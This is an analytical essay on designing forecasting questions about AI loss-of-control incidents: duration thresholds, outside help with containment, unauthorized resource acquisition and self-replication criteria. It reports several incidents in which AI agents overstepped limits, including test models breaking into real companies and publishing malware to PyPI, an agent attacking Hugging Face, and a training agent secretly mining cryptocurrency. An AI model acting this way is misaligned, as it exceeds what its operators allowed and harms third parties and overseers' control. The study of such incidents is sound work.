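Both formulas give 50% at 12 hours, and they stay close for the first day. After that they separate quickly:

| Threshold | Still active (exponential) | Still active (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 3 days | 1.6% | 14% |
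| 7 days | 0.006% | 6.7% |

Under the exponential distribution, about one incident in 16,000 lasts at least a week, so a question with a 7-day threshold would almost certainly never resolve YES. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, about one in 15 does, and a few years with many incidents could produce several that meet the threshold. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how often stop attempts fail and how long a typical incident lasts, but still disagree by a factor of about 1,000 about the share of incidents that meet the 7-day threshold.

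The difference comes from incidents that have already lasted a while. With the exponential distribution, an incident always has about a 6% chance of ending in the next hour, so after a week of failure the operator still has an even chance of succeeding within another 12 hours. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of ending falls as time passes. After a week, the operator would have to wait another seven and a half days for an even chance of success.

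A heavy tail can arise even if no agent gets better at surviving. Suppose each incident has its own fixed hourly rate of ending, high for an agent on one laptop and low for one with copies in several countries. Incidents with high rates end quickly, so most of those that remain after a week have low rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of one-twelfth per hour, the result is exactly the heavy-tailed formula above.

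This is a good reason to expect a heavy tail, because AI incidents differ a lot. But operators try stronger measures when the first ones fail, and eventually someone cuts the power to a building. That would thin the tail, at least for systems that stay where their operators can reach them. The heavy-tailed formula also can't hold for arbitrarily long durations, since it implies that the average duration is infinite.

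The incidents of 2026 don't show which distribution is right. The accounts of the email case don't give the time between the first message and the shutdown. Nobody tried to stop the Medicare agent, and OpenAI's attempt in July came after the attack on Hugging Face was over. The AI Security Institute ended its test runs within an hour of the alert, but one short incident is consistent with either distribution. Even ten incidents that all ended within a week would be weak evidence against the heavy-tailed distribution, which would produce such a run half the time. It would take 44 such incidents to bring that chance below 5%.

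Until someone has that many cases, a forecast on a 7-day question depends mainly on the assumed shape of the tail. The question is also very sensitive to resolution errors. If the exponential distribution is right and resolvers wrongly record one incident in 1,000 as lasting more than seven days, perhaps by counting a forgotten checkpoint, about 94% of the incidents that appear to meet the threshold will be errors. A 3-day threshold is better for learning about the tail. It still excludes most slow shutdowns, and the two distributions differ enough there (1.6% against 14%) that a couple of dozen well-documented incidents could start to distinguish them.

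## Needing outside help to contain the system

Even with a 24-hour threshold, a question can count cases where the operator was merely slow, perhaps because it keeps poor records of what it is running. To exclude these cases, a question writer can ask whether the operator could have contained the agent without outside help. If a company has closed every program and revoked every key it controls, but the agent keeps running until someone outside the company takes a server offline, the company could not have contained it alone.

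Outsiders also keep records that the operator can't withhold. On 18 July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing uploaded malware to PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. In *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite*, Hakan (2026) describes using PyPI's public change log to check how quickly PyPI had isolated the package.

But anyone searching PyPI's record first had to know which package to look for. PyPI deals with malware routinely, and before Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July, outsiders had little reason to connect this package with AI. A question that closed on 25 July would have resolved NO for lack of evidence, although PyPI's record had by then been public for a week.

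Bollinger and colleagues point out that a small number of cloud providers handle the computing behind frontier models, which makes their network traffic the most reliable place to look for an escaped agent. However, these providers do not currently monitor for AI risks, and like AI companies they can keep their logs private. A cloud provider may therefore be the company most likely to shut down an escaped agent, but also one of the least likely to publish the time of the shutdown.

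### When help is necessary

Outside help is most naturally defined as help without which the system would have stayed active, which lawyers call a but-for test. Read literally, this definition excludes almost all help, because nearly every agent would eventually stop anyway when its session timed out, its budget ran out, or someone noticed what it was spending. The criteria therefore need a time limit, such as whether the agent would have stayed active for another 24 hours without the help.

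The test can also give the wrong answer when two outsiders act at once. Suppose a hosting company cuts off an agent's servers at the same moment that a network company blocks all its traffic. Either action would have been enough, so neither was necessary, and a resolver who reads the question literally could answer NO even though the operator could not have contained the agent alone. It is better to ask what would have happened if no outsider had acted.

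Cases are harder to judge when the operator doesn't know about the agent, because it won't stop the agent even if it easily could. When Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so would not have ended it that day, but it could have stopped the agents if it had known. What the operator *would* have done matters for judging whether oversight was poor, and what it *could* have done matters for judging whether the agent was hard to control.

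A request for outside help is weak evidence that the operator needed it, so a forecasting question that counted requests would mostly measure how cautious operators are. Suppose operators cannot contain one incident in 20 without outside help. They always ask for help in those cases, and out of caution they also ask in 30% of the others. They then ask in 33.5% of all incidents (5% plus 28.5%), but only about 15% of those requests come from operators that needed the help.

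Better evidence would be records showing that the operator's attempts failed, that an outsider then acted, and that the system showed no further activity afterwards. A resolver should be wary of what either party says later, because the operator will want to say that it had the system under control, and a security company that sells this kind of help has a motive to say that it didn't.

In Gruetzemacher's sequence, containment means only stopping the incident. Much of the help that outsiders give, such as reading logs, warning victims and rebuilding servers, therefore doesn't count as containment.

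Stolen passwords are a borderline case, because often only the victim can change them. Changing a password may help to contain an agent that is still using it, but it is cleanup if the operator has already switched the agent off. A resolver can usually tell which applies by checking whether the agent was still active when the victim changed the password.

### Who counts as an outsider

Even a good definition of necessary help is no use until the criteria specify whose help counts. The table suggests some rules.

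| Party | How it might help | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Shuts down servers that the operator rents | Operator's own means |
| Cloud host | Removes copies from other customers' servers | Outside help |
| Package registry or code-hosting site | Removes malware that the agent published | Outside help, if the question covers the malware as well as the agent |
| Victim's security team | Locks the agent out | Outside help, if this ends the unauthorized activity |
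| Contractor | Finds and closes the agent's programs | Operator's own means, if hired before the incident |
| Model's developer | Cuts off a customer's agent | Outside help, unless the customer could have done it |
| Police or government | Seizes machines or orders a network to disconnect them | Outside help, unless the operator could have stopped the agent but refused |

The contractor rule is a compromise. If contractors always counted as outsiders, a small company that outsources its security would be counted as needing outside help in almost every incident. But if they never did, a rich company could hire many security firms on the day of the escape and still be counted as having contained the system itself.

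The exception for refusal matters because governments can compel companies as well as help them. If a court orders a company to switch off a profitable agent and the company does so in a minute, the company was able to stop the agent but had been unwilling to.

Forecasting questions also need a rule for automatic measures. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which people set up in advance and which trigger without a further decision, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. If a hosting company's circuit-breaker stops an agent before any human has noticed, the simplest rule is to treat the stop like any other action by that company.

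The boundaries matter less for the largest incidents than for smaller ones, which are harder to judge. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need in order to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. No operator controls all of these, so a system that had spread that far would meet the criterion under almost any wording.

### Rented and owned data centres

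Many companies run their agents on rented servers. When an engineer asks for a server to be deleted, the hosting company's software deletes it. On a loose reading of "outside help", almost every successful shutdown in the cloud therefore involves it.

A question writer can exclude the controls that any customer has and count only special action by the host's staff, but this still favours companies that own their data centres. Suppose the same agent locks the administrators out at two companies. One owns its data centre, so its own staff unplug the machines. The other rents, so it asks its host's staff to unplug them. The question would resolve NO for the first company and YES for the second, although the agent behaved identically at both.

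This could also distort a trend. Suppose ten agents a year lock out their administrators in this way, and eight of them run on rented machines. Those eight would count towards the question. If companies then built enough of their own data centres that only four of the ten ran on rented machines, the count would halve even though the agents were no easier to control.

The table avoids this by treating a host's power over rented machines as the operator's own. One wording that follows these rules is:

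> This question resolves YES if an AI system takes actions its operator has not permitted, and the operator could not have ended them by its own means within 24 hours of learning about them. The operator's own means are its staff, contractors it had already hired, and the machines and accounts it owned or rented when the incident began. They include a hosting company's power to shut down machines the operator rents. Help with investigation, notification or repair does not affect the resolution, nor does whether anyone else contained the system.

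As in the nested questions, the last sentence prevents a NO when outsiders also fail. The drawback of treating owners and renters alike is that a lockout no longer counts for either. Someone who thinks having to phone the host is already a loss of control will consider the resulting NO false, and would do better with a question about whether an operator's ordinary controls failed.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026

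Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic found the break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, which it reviewed after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

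In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also described how the activity had ended in each case:

| Model | What ended the activity |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs against one company) | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the victim's server stopped responding |
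| Internal research model | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model used up its token budget (the amount of text it could process) |

Anthropic did not deliberately end any of these runs, and there is no sign that an outsider tried to. It is unclear why the server in the Opus 4.7 case stopped responding. If the victim's staff had cut the agent off, a loosely worded question might count that as outside help, but an ordinary crash should not count. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

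The internal model probably stopped by chance. When Anthropic restarted it from the same point many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of trials. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A question about outside help would resolve NO in both cases, because Anthropic could have ended either run itself if it had been watching.

Anthropic, too, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations by itself, on 23 July, the day its review began. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Irregular then helped with the investigation, and METR has since agreed to carry out an independent one. None of this counts as help with containment under the definitions above.

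### Who removed the package

The malicious package is the only part of the incident that outsiders clearly ended. It ran on 15 real systems, one of which leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

According to Anthropic's July account, PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically after roughly an hour. Tanrıverdi, the journalist behind the newsletter, credits Kamil Mańkowski, a security researcher in Vienna. Tanrıverdi's report for the German broadcaster ZDF, *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic*, describes how Mańkowski examined the package after his own system flagged it. He warned PyPI, which quarantined the package 18 minutes later. Both accounts could be right if his warning set off an automatic quarantine.

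The sources differ on the timing. The newsletter counts the 18 minutes from the package's publication instead of from the warning, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* gives about 90 minutes in total. The model published three versions, so these figures may not all measure the same thing. The timing doesn't affect the answer, because Mańkowski and PyPI are both outsiders.

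Funding from Anthropic makes PyPI's independence slightly less clear. According to Root.cz's *Python Software Foundation dostala 1,5 milionu dolarů od společnosti Anthropic*, Anthropic had agreed to give the foundation behind PyPI $1.5 million over two years, partly for tools that automatically check every uploaded package. PyPI should still count as an outsider, because a donor can't order it to remove something. But a question writer who excludes parties with "financial ties" to the operator would unintentionally exclude PyPI.

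The package case would resolve differently under three reasonable wordings:

| Wording | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside party helped to contain the incident | YES | PyPI removed the package |
| Without outsiders, the harmful activity would have lasted another 24 hours | Probably YES | Anthropic found the incident five or six days after the upload |
| The operator could not have ended the activity within 24 hours of learning about it | Probably NO | Anthropic could have ended the run and perhaps deleted the package |

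The first wording is too loose. Registries remove malware every week, and removing it doesn't necessarily stop whoever uploaded it. In a case that didn't involve a rogue agent, TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined a malicious release after 31 minutes, and that the attackers uploaded a new one two minutes later. Anthropic's model was also working on another package when its session ended, so although PyPI had contained the first package, it had not contained the agent.

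Under the second wording, the question resolves YES only if "harmful activity" includes the package's activity as well as the agent's. Even then, the harm avoided may have been small. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages to scan them, so it is unclear how many ordinary users the package would have reached. If Mańkowski had not acted, one of the other security companies might have reported the package, so the criteria should consider all outside help together.

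The third answer depends on whether Anthropic could recover the password to the PyPI account, which the model had registered itself. If the password was in Anthropic's record of the run, the company could have logged in and deleted the package. If not, it would have had to ask PyPI, and the criterion would arguably be met even though PyPI could remove the package in minutes. Question writers can avoid this problem by leaving published malware out of the main question and covering it in a separate one.

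Besides Anthropic's own posts, a resolver could cite OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware. The entry attributes the package to Anthropic's agent, though the attribution is presumably based on what Anthropic disclosed.

### Emergency thresholds and reporting laws

These questions would be much easier to resolve if an authority announced that an operator could no longer contain an incident on its own. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalating risks. Two companies with the same runaway agent could therefore call for help at very different points, or one might never call.

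Somani and colleagues recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, and several now require it or have agreed rules for it. A legal duty to report is not an emergency response, but it could give question writers a ready-made trigger. The main candidates are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | What it would miss |
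|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An agent that nobody can contain but that has injured no one |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours | Much the same, and everything before 2027, when the act takes effect |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A persistent agent that does too little harm to count as serious |

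SB 53 lists "loss of control" among its triggers, but only where it causes death or bodily injury, and it doesn't define the phrase. The deception trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's incidents would probably not meet either trigger, because there are no reports of injuries and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The EU Code is more likely to cover them, since a break-in at a real company could be a serious cybersecurity breach.

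All three rules require the model's developer to report, but the developer may not be the operator. If a small business loses control of an agent built on someone else's model and its hosting company has to step in, the developer may never find out. The rules also don't depend on who contained the system, so a developer has to report a lethal agent that it stopped in one minute but may not have to report a harmless one that took three governments to remove.

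Most of the reports will also stay private. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information. It would be reasonable to ask forecasters whether the first summary will include any incidents. That question would be easy to resolve, but a YES would mostly be evidence about injuries and deception.

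Voluntary disclosures are more promising for this criterion. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the companies' accounts of the summer's incidents varied in detail, judged AISI's report the most thorough, and asked what a standard disclosure form should look like. Such a form could include fields for who ended the activity, when, and what the operator had already tried.

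## Acquiring resources without authorization

A disclosure form could also list what the AI system obtained during the incident, such as computing power, money, accounts or access to other people's machines. Question writers like thresholds based on these resources because a resolver can count them and the supplier usually keeps a record. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS, Amazon's cloud service, logs a new server within minutes, and the cost reaches the customer's bill about a day later. A bill is much easier to interpret than a model's motives, but outsiders normally see it only if the customer publishes it.

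Extra resources can also make a system harder to stop. Suppose an operator's clean-up has a 95% chance of removing each copy of an agent. If there are 50 copies and each removal is independent, the chance of removing them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and a single surviving copy might make more.

An agent can acquire resources without authorization and be no harder to switch off than before, for example if it spends its user's money on an expensive sofa without permission.

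### Self-replication onto 50 devices

Metaculus has a series of questions called "AI Warning Signs", and one of them is about self-replication. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a market that resolves the same way, reproduces the criteria. The question resolves YES if, according to credible sources, an AI system based on a large language model or similar model replicates itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. The fine print has four clauses:

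| Clause | What it excludes | What still counts |
|---|---|---|
| The system must spread without continued human control | Malware that waits for a human's signal before it makes more copies | A program that spreads when victims click a link, or that sends data back to its maker |
| Accidents and deliberate releases both count | Nothing, but it prevents disputes about motive | A criminal's self-copying program |
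| At least one copy must be live and must itself replicate | One system that sends its weights to 50 machines, where they lie dormant | A single live copy that makes another, even if most of the rest are dormant |
| At least 10 devices must have a different owner | A spread almost entirely inside one company, with 41 of 50 devices | 40 devices at one company and 10 at another |

The clause on deliberate release fits poorly with loss of control, since a criminal who can still switch off her obedient program hasn't lost control of it. The first clause doesn't exclude this case, because it requires only that the program not *rely* on human control, and a program can meet that requirement even if she has an unused off-switch. But the off-switch would matter little to her victims, and a resolver might never learn whether she had one. The deliberate-release clause is reasonable for a question about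 warning signs, as long as nobody reads a YES as evidence that an AI system escaped.

The fine print does not require the devices' owners to object. An experiment that two universities agreed to run on 50 of their own machines could arguably resolve the question YES. The title includes "on the open internet", but the ownership clause was meant to cover that condition. Other question writers have addressed consent directly. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, with the AI software on each one deploying the software on the next against the owner's will. It resolved NO. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* specifies that "user" means the new hardware's user, and excludes controlled demonstrations of deliberately made viruses.

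What counts as a copy is also unclear. Most of today's agents consist of a small program that sends requests to a large model on a company's servers. If only the small program spreads to 50 devices, the AI system has arguably replicated, but the company could disable every copy by refusing their requests. It could not disable copies this way if they included the model's weights and ran the model themselves. The fine print mentions weights in an example but doesn't require the system to copy them.

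The ownership clause also causes a problem with cloud servers. Fifty customers of the same cloud provider may be renting machines that all belong to the provider. An agent that spread to all those machines would fail the clause on a literal reading, even though it had 50 separate victims. Changing the wording to "owned or rented by" would fix this.

A threshold of 50 devices mostly separates programs that keep spreading from programs that stop. The table gives the chance that a single release ever reaches a given number of devices if each copy makes R further copies on average. It assumes that copies behave independently, that devices never run out, and that the number of further copies follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of random events).

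| R | Reaches 5 devices | Reaches 50 devices | Reaches 5,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | Less than one in a million | Almost zero |
| 0.9 | 31% | 4% | Almost zero |
| 1.5 | 64% | 58% | 58% |

A threshold of 5 devices would count some programs that were about to die out. A threshold of 50 excludes nearly all of those, and raising it to 5,000 would exclude few of the programs that spread well. So 50 is a sensible choice for a single release. It is less reliable if people release many programs, because with 20 releases at R = 0.9, at least one is more likely than not to reach 50 devices.

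None of the 2026 incidents described so far comes close. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers during the attack on Hugging Face, took full control of one and gained administrator access to several clusters. But running a command on a server doesn't put a copy of the AI there, and the agents stayed on OpenAI's machines. The package that Anthropic's model published ran on 15 systems, but it was ordinary malware and did not contain the model. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 12* (2026), an automatically written blog, summarizes a laboratory experiment led by the University of Toronto in which AI-driven programs spread through several generations of machines, but only inside an isolated network that the researchers had set up for the purpose.

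Manifold's traders put the chance of a YES resolution at 82% in April 2025. Deliberate releases count as YES, so much of that 82% could reflect traders' expectation that criminals will release an AI on purpose.

### Access to other people's systems

Other questions ask only whether an AI system got into a computer it had no permission to use. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had a deadline at the end of 2024. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and it resolved NO.

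Forecasts were much higher for the same question with a 2033 deadline. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which copies the Metaculus version, put it at 88% in April 2025. Metaculus forecasters were at 95% that June, according to a list of related questions on the site's *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023). A search in October 2026 found no record that either site had resolved the 2033 version, so it isn't known whether the resolvers have accepted or rejected the incidents of that summer.

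There are good grounds for a YES. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude models had "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations", which is almost the wording of the title. Willison (2026) links to a report that Google's Gemini also got into three companies' systems during tests in May, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. The access was unauthorized even where the credentials were public.

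The difficult word is "independently", which the background text explains as "without human guidance". Someone could argue that people guided these models by telling them to hack something. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that OpenAI's model was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still considers it a misaligned AI going rogue. It assumes that the prompt didn't forbid hacking other companies for the answers. OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it could hardly have been guiding the models. The better reading is that an AI system acts independently if no human chose the target or approved the break-in, and the Hugging Face attack meets that test.

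Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks about systems outside the AI's "designated environment". This is easier to apply to a test than "unauthorized", because the people running the test normally decide in advance which machines the AI may reach. In November 2025 the median forecast was 20 November 2028, with a 25% chance of a date before 8 April 2027. If the incidents of 2026 count, the event came earlier than most forecasters expected.

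After the attack on Hugging Face, forecasters could also ask about particular assets. Metaculus has a question on whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the July "swarm" of agents took any of OpenAI's model weights. Its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. Weights matter more for control than most stolen data, since whoever has them can run the model elsewhere. But the question depends on confirmation, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

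### The question on restricted systems

Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* sets a much higher bar. The market opens with a passage from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that catalogues risks from AI, and runs to the end of 2045. To resolve YES, an incident must meet all of these conditions:

- A deployed AI system, on its own initiative, gets into something that is access-controlled because misuse could cause serious harm, or gives somebody else new access to it. Power grids, non-public stores of severe software exploits and files on dangerous pathogens are among the examples.
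- No human explicitly told it to break in. "Improve our security" is an acceptable instruction, but "hack this lab's control system" isn't.
- An official report describes the incident, or a major news organization reports officials' findings.
- A government body or international organization calls it a serious security breach, or uses equivalent words.

The attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. According to Schneier, it affected material that included challenges and solutions for CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. This was arguably a non-public store of exploits, although test solutions are probably less dangerous than "severe" implies. The agents also may not count as "deployed", because OpenAI was testing them. The market excludes tests on "fake or fully simulated systems" unless officials later treat them as a genuine breach. That exclusion doesn't cover a test that reached a real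 company, but a resolver would still have to decide whether the word "deployed" rules it out.

Relying on an official's words means the resolver doesn't have to judge how serious a breach was. But officials may have political reasons to exaggerate or to keep quiet. Australia's prime minister complained about the Medicare case, though a portal for public spending figures probably isn't a high-risk system. If the same agent had entered a power station's controls and the government had kept it secret, the market would have stayed open. In February 2026, the Manifold market had only five traders and stood at 60%.

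The OECD's monitor uses a much lower standard. Its AI-generated entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) treats unauthorized access and attempted harm as sufficient for an "incident", even when people contained an attack before it did damage. A resolver could use that entry to find cases for the question on unauthorized access, but not to show that a breach was serious.

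### Whose permission counts

"Unauthorized" can mean that the AI's operator didn't permit it to acquire a resource, or that the resource's owner didn't permit anyone to take it. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which applies the second meaning. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, which is likely one obstacle to a prosecution but also makes the case interesting for a question about loss of control.

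The two kinds of permission give four combinations:

| | The owner permits it | The owner doesn't permit it |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator permits it** | An agent rents a server as instructed | An agent hacks a company as instructed |
| **The operator doesn't permit it** | An agent spends its operator's money on servers nobody wanted | An agent in a test breaks into a real company |

Only the bottom row bears on whether the operator controls the AI. The self-replication question isn't limited to either row, since it allows deliberate releases and doesn't mention consent. The questions on unauthorized access concern the right-hand column, and the word "independently" is supposed to limit them to its bottom cell.

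Authorization is hardest to judge when an agent has broad permissions. An administrator's password lets the agent do almost anything, but its operator hasn't agreed to everything the password allows. A resolver should therefore judge authorization by the task and any limits the operator set before the run, not by what the credentials made possible. If the operator set no limits, the resolver should count an acquisition as unauthorized only if it had no plausible connection to the task.

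Many people worry about an AI that gathers far more resources than it needs because they help with its task. This rule would excuse such an AI whenever its operator had been vague, which is a serious drawback. Operators can prevent this by setting a spending cap. If an agent with a $100 cap finds a way to spend $5,000, the spending is clearly unauthorized, and nobody has to argue about what the operator would have wanted.

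By contrast, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market on scams resolves YES if an AI system independently tricks someone out of at least $500, provided that nobody *explicitly* instructed it to scam people. An agent given a vague instruction such as "make as much money as you can" could therefore qualify. This rule works for fraud because few honest operators would want their AI to commit it, but it would be far too loose for renting servers.

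A tester who switches off safeguards doesn't necessarily authorize the actions this makes possible. The AI Security Institute turned off filters to see models attack simulated networks, but this didn't authorize attacks on real software developers. Authorization should cover only the targets the tester set, even if an internet connection is open.

A user may also consent when a provider doesn't. If a user tells an agent to open 20 free accounts with a cloud company that allows one per person, the agent breaks the company's rules on its user's instructions, so the case belongs in the top row. The accounts would be an unauthorized acquisition only if the user hadn't wanted them.

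### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The diverted computing power that Krueger describes is a good test of these rules. The main account is *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that trained the agent, ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

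The agent had diverted graphics processors from its training to mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the servers' defences. According to the report, no prompt had called for either action, and the task didn't require them. Under the rule for broad permissions, both actions are clearly unauthorized.

It is less clear that the agent acquired anything. The team had already provided the processors, so the agent misused computing power it had rather than gaining more. Any coins it mined would be new money, but the report doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. The question on shutting down a power-seeking AI counts "requisitioning a large amount of compute", and resolvers might disagree about both "requisitioning" and "large". A question writer who wants such cases to count should write "gains or diverts".

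Krueger's article places the mining in March 2026, but the report describing it is dated December 2025, so the mining probably happened before 2026. A question about incidents in 2026 could still easily resolve YES because of the later news coverage.

Almost all the evidence comes from the developer, but it is detailed and unflattering, which makes it more credible. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent resisted being stopped. The team analysed the logs and created training data to discourage similar behaviour, as one would expect if they still controlled the system.

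### The DN42 agent's cloud bill

In May 2026, another agent ran up a large bill using its operator's own account. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account from the side of DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, explaining that its user wanted an index of the network and that its AWS key would expire the following week.

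InfoQ reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. The agent chose five large servers, plus other services, to scan the DN42 network at 20 gigabits per second. It then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged a card $6,531.30. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

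This was wasteful, but probably not unauthorized. The operator had asked for a scan, provided the account and apparently set no spending limit. The servers were far too large for the scan, but that was their purpose. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", which sounds more like disappointment with a tool than a complaint about disobedience.

The agent may have broken a different rule when it submitted a request to add its own registration, because it had earlier told DN42 that it couldn't write code in repositories without its user's explicit permission. If the user hadn't agreed, submitting the request was a clearer breach than running up the cloud bill, even though the request cost nothing.

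Lan Tian explains that DN42's members often tolerate scans if whoever runs them announces them first, lets people opt out and keeps the rate reasonable. Members could object to the agent's plans even if its operator still had control of it. Some of them also played tricks on the agent, and they may have caused part of the bill, since two of the post's headings are "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic".

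A question with a dollar threshold, such as $5,000, would also need to specify whether refunds count, because AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The price at the time of acquisition is a better measure, since a refund depends on the provider's generosity and not on what the AI did.

InfoQ describes the case alongside a $14,000 charge at a three-person agency, which a resolver should treat differently. Attackers had stolen the agency's keys and used them to run Claude, so the AI was the resource they acquired without permission and did not acquire anything itself.

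### Resources the operator can take back

Resource use was unauthorized in the mining case and probably authorized in the DN42 case, but both operators could take back everything their agents had used. The DN42 operator took about 24 hours to shut the agent down because they hadn't noticed the spending. A threshold in dollars or processors wouldn't distinguish either case from one where the operator couldn't recover the resources.

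A question about unauthorized acquisition alone therefore measures whether an AI exceeded its permissions, and a YES wouldn't show that anyone had trouble getting the resources back. Such breaches are still worth forecasting, because an AI that takes what it needs for a test may take more for a larger task. The Institute for Security and Technology is right to treat them as one warning sign among several. Another sign it identified, in the attack on Hugging Face, was a model pursuing a narrow goal too single-mindedly, using stolen credentials as one of its means.

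To measure loss of control, a question should require that the system still holds or uses the resources some time after its operator has tried to take them away. Live copies on other people's machines would often meet that condition, which is the best argument for the self-replication question despite its gaps. The price of the resources is a poor guide to how hard they are to take back. An operator can delete $6,000 worth of servers from its own account in a few minutes, but a $5 server may be much harder to remove if the agent rented it under a false name and nobody else knows the password.

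## How a stricter threshold changes the chance of ever resolving

Some questions would count stolen resources only if the AI system keeps them after its operator tries to take them back. These questions will resolve YES less often than questions that count any theft, which may be what their writers want. But a threshold can be so strict that forecasters never find out whether they were right. A question writer can estimate this risk before publishing.

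### Four ways to end without a YES

If a question about loss of control hasn't resolved YES, there are four possible explanations:

| What happened | What the record shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No incident met the threshold | NO, correctly | A lower threshold or a later deadline |
| An incident met the threshold, but nobody could prove it | NO, wrongly | More time for evidence, or a panel that can answer with a probability |
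| Nothing has qualified yet, and the question has no closing date | Still open | A closing date |
| An event was so severe that nobody settled the question | Still open, or no record at all | A question about a less severe event |

A correct NO teaches forecasters little if they all expected it, and a wrong NO looks the same as a correct one. A question about break-ins by AI agents that closed in June 2026 could easily have wrongly resolved NO, because Anthropic didn't disclose its January incident until September.

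Questions that ask *when* something will happen usually have no default answer, and the track record on them is misleading while some are still open. Suppose a site has 20 such questions, and in five the event happens earlier than the crowd expected. For a while, only those five have scores, so the forecasters will seem to have predicted dates that were too late, even if their dates turn out to be right on average across all 20.

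An event can leave a question unresolved without killing everyone. If an attack on power grids put a forecasting site out of business, its questions might never resolve, even if most of its users survived.

Different kinds of strictness make different ones of these outcomes more likely. A longer duration threshold mostly leads to correct NOs and long waits. A clause about the system's motive, or about what its operator could have done, makes more incidents impossible to prove. A higher damage threshold moves the question closer to events that would leave nobody able to resolve it.

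### Incidents per year and the share that qualify

Suppose incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, and a share p of them meets the threshold. Over T years, the expected number of qualifying incidents is λpT. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none is exp(−λpT), so the chance of at least one is:

P(YES by T) = 1 − exp(−λpT)

Take an invented rate of ten incidents a year in which an operator tries to stop a misbehaving agent, and a question that runs for two years. The exponential and heavy-tailed curves for how long agents outlast a stop attempt supply p:

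| Threshold | Chance of YES (exponential) | Chance of YES (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99.3% (p = 1/4) | 99.9% (p = 1/3) |
| 3 days | 27% (p = 1/64) | 94% (p = 1/7) |
| 7 days | 0.1% (p = 0.00006) | 74% (p = 1/15) |

With a heavy tail, raising the threshold from one day to seven excludes four-fifths of the incidents that used to qualify, but the chance of a YES falls only from 99.9% to 74%, because at least one of twenty incidents is still likely to qualify. When λpT is well below 1, however, halving p roughly halves the chance of a YES.

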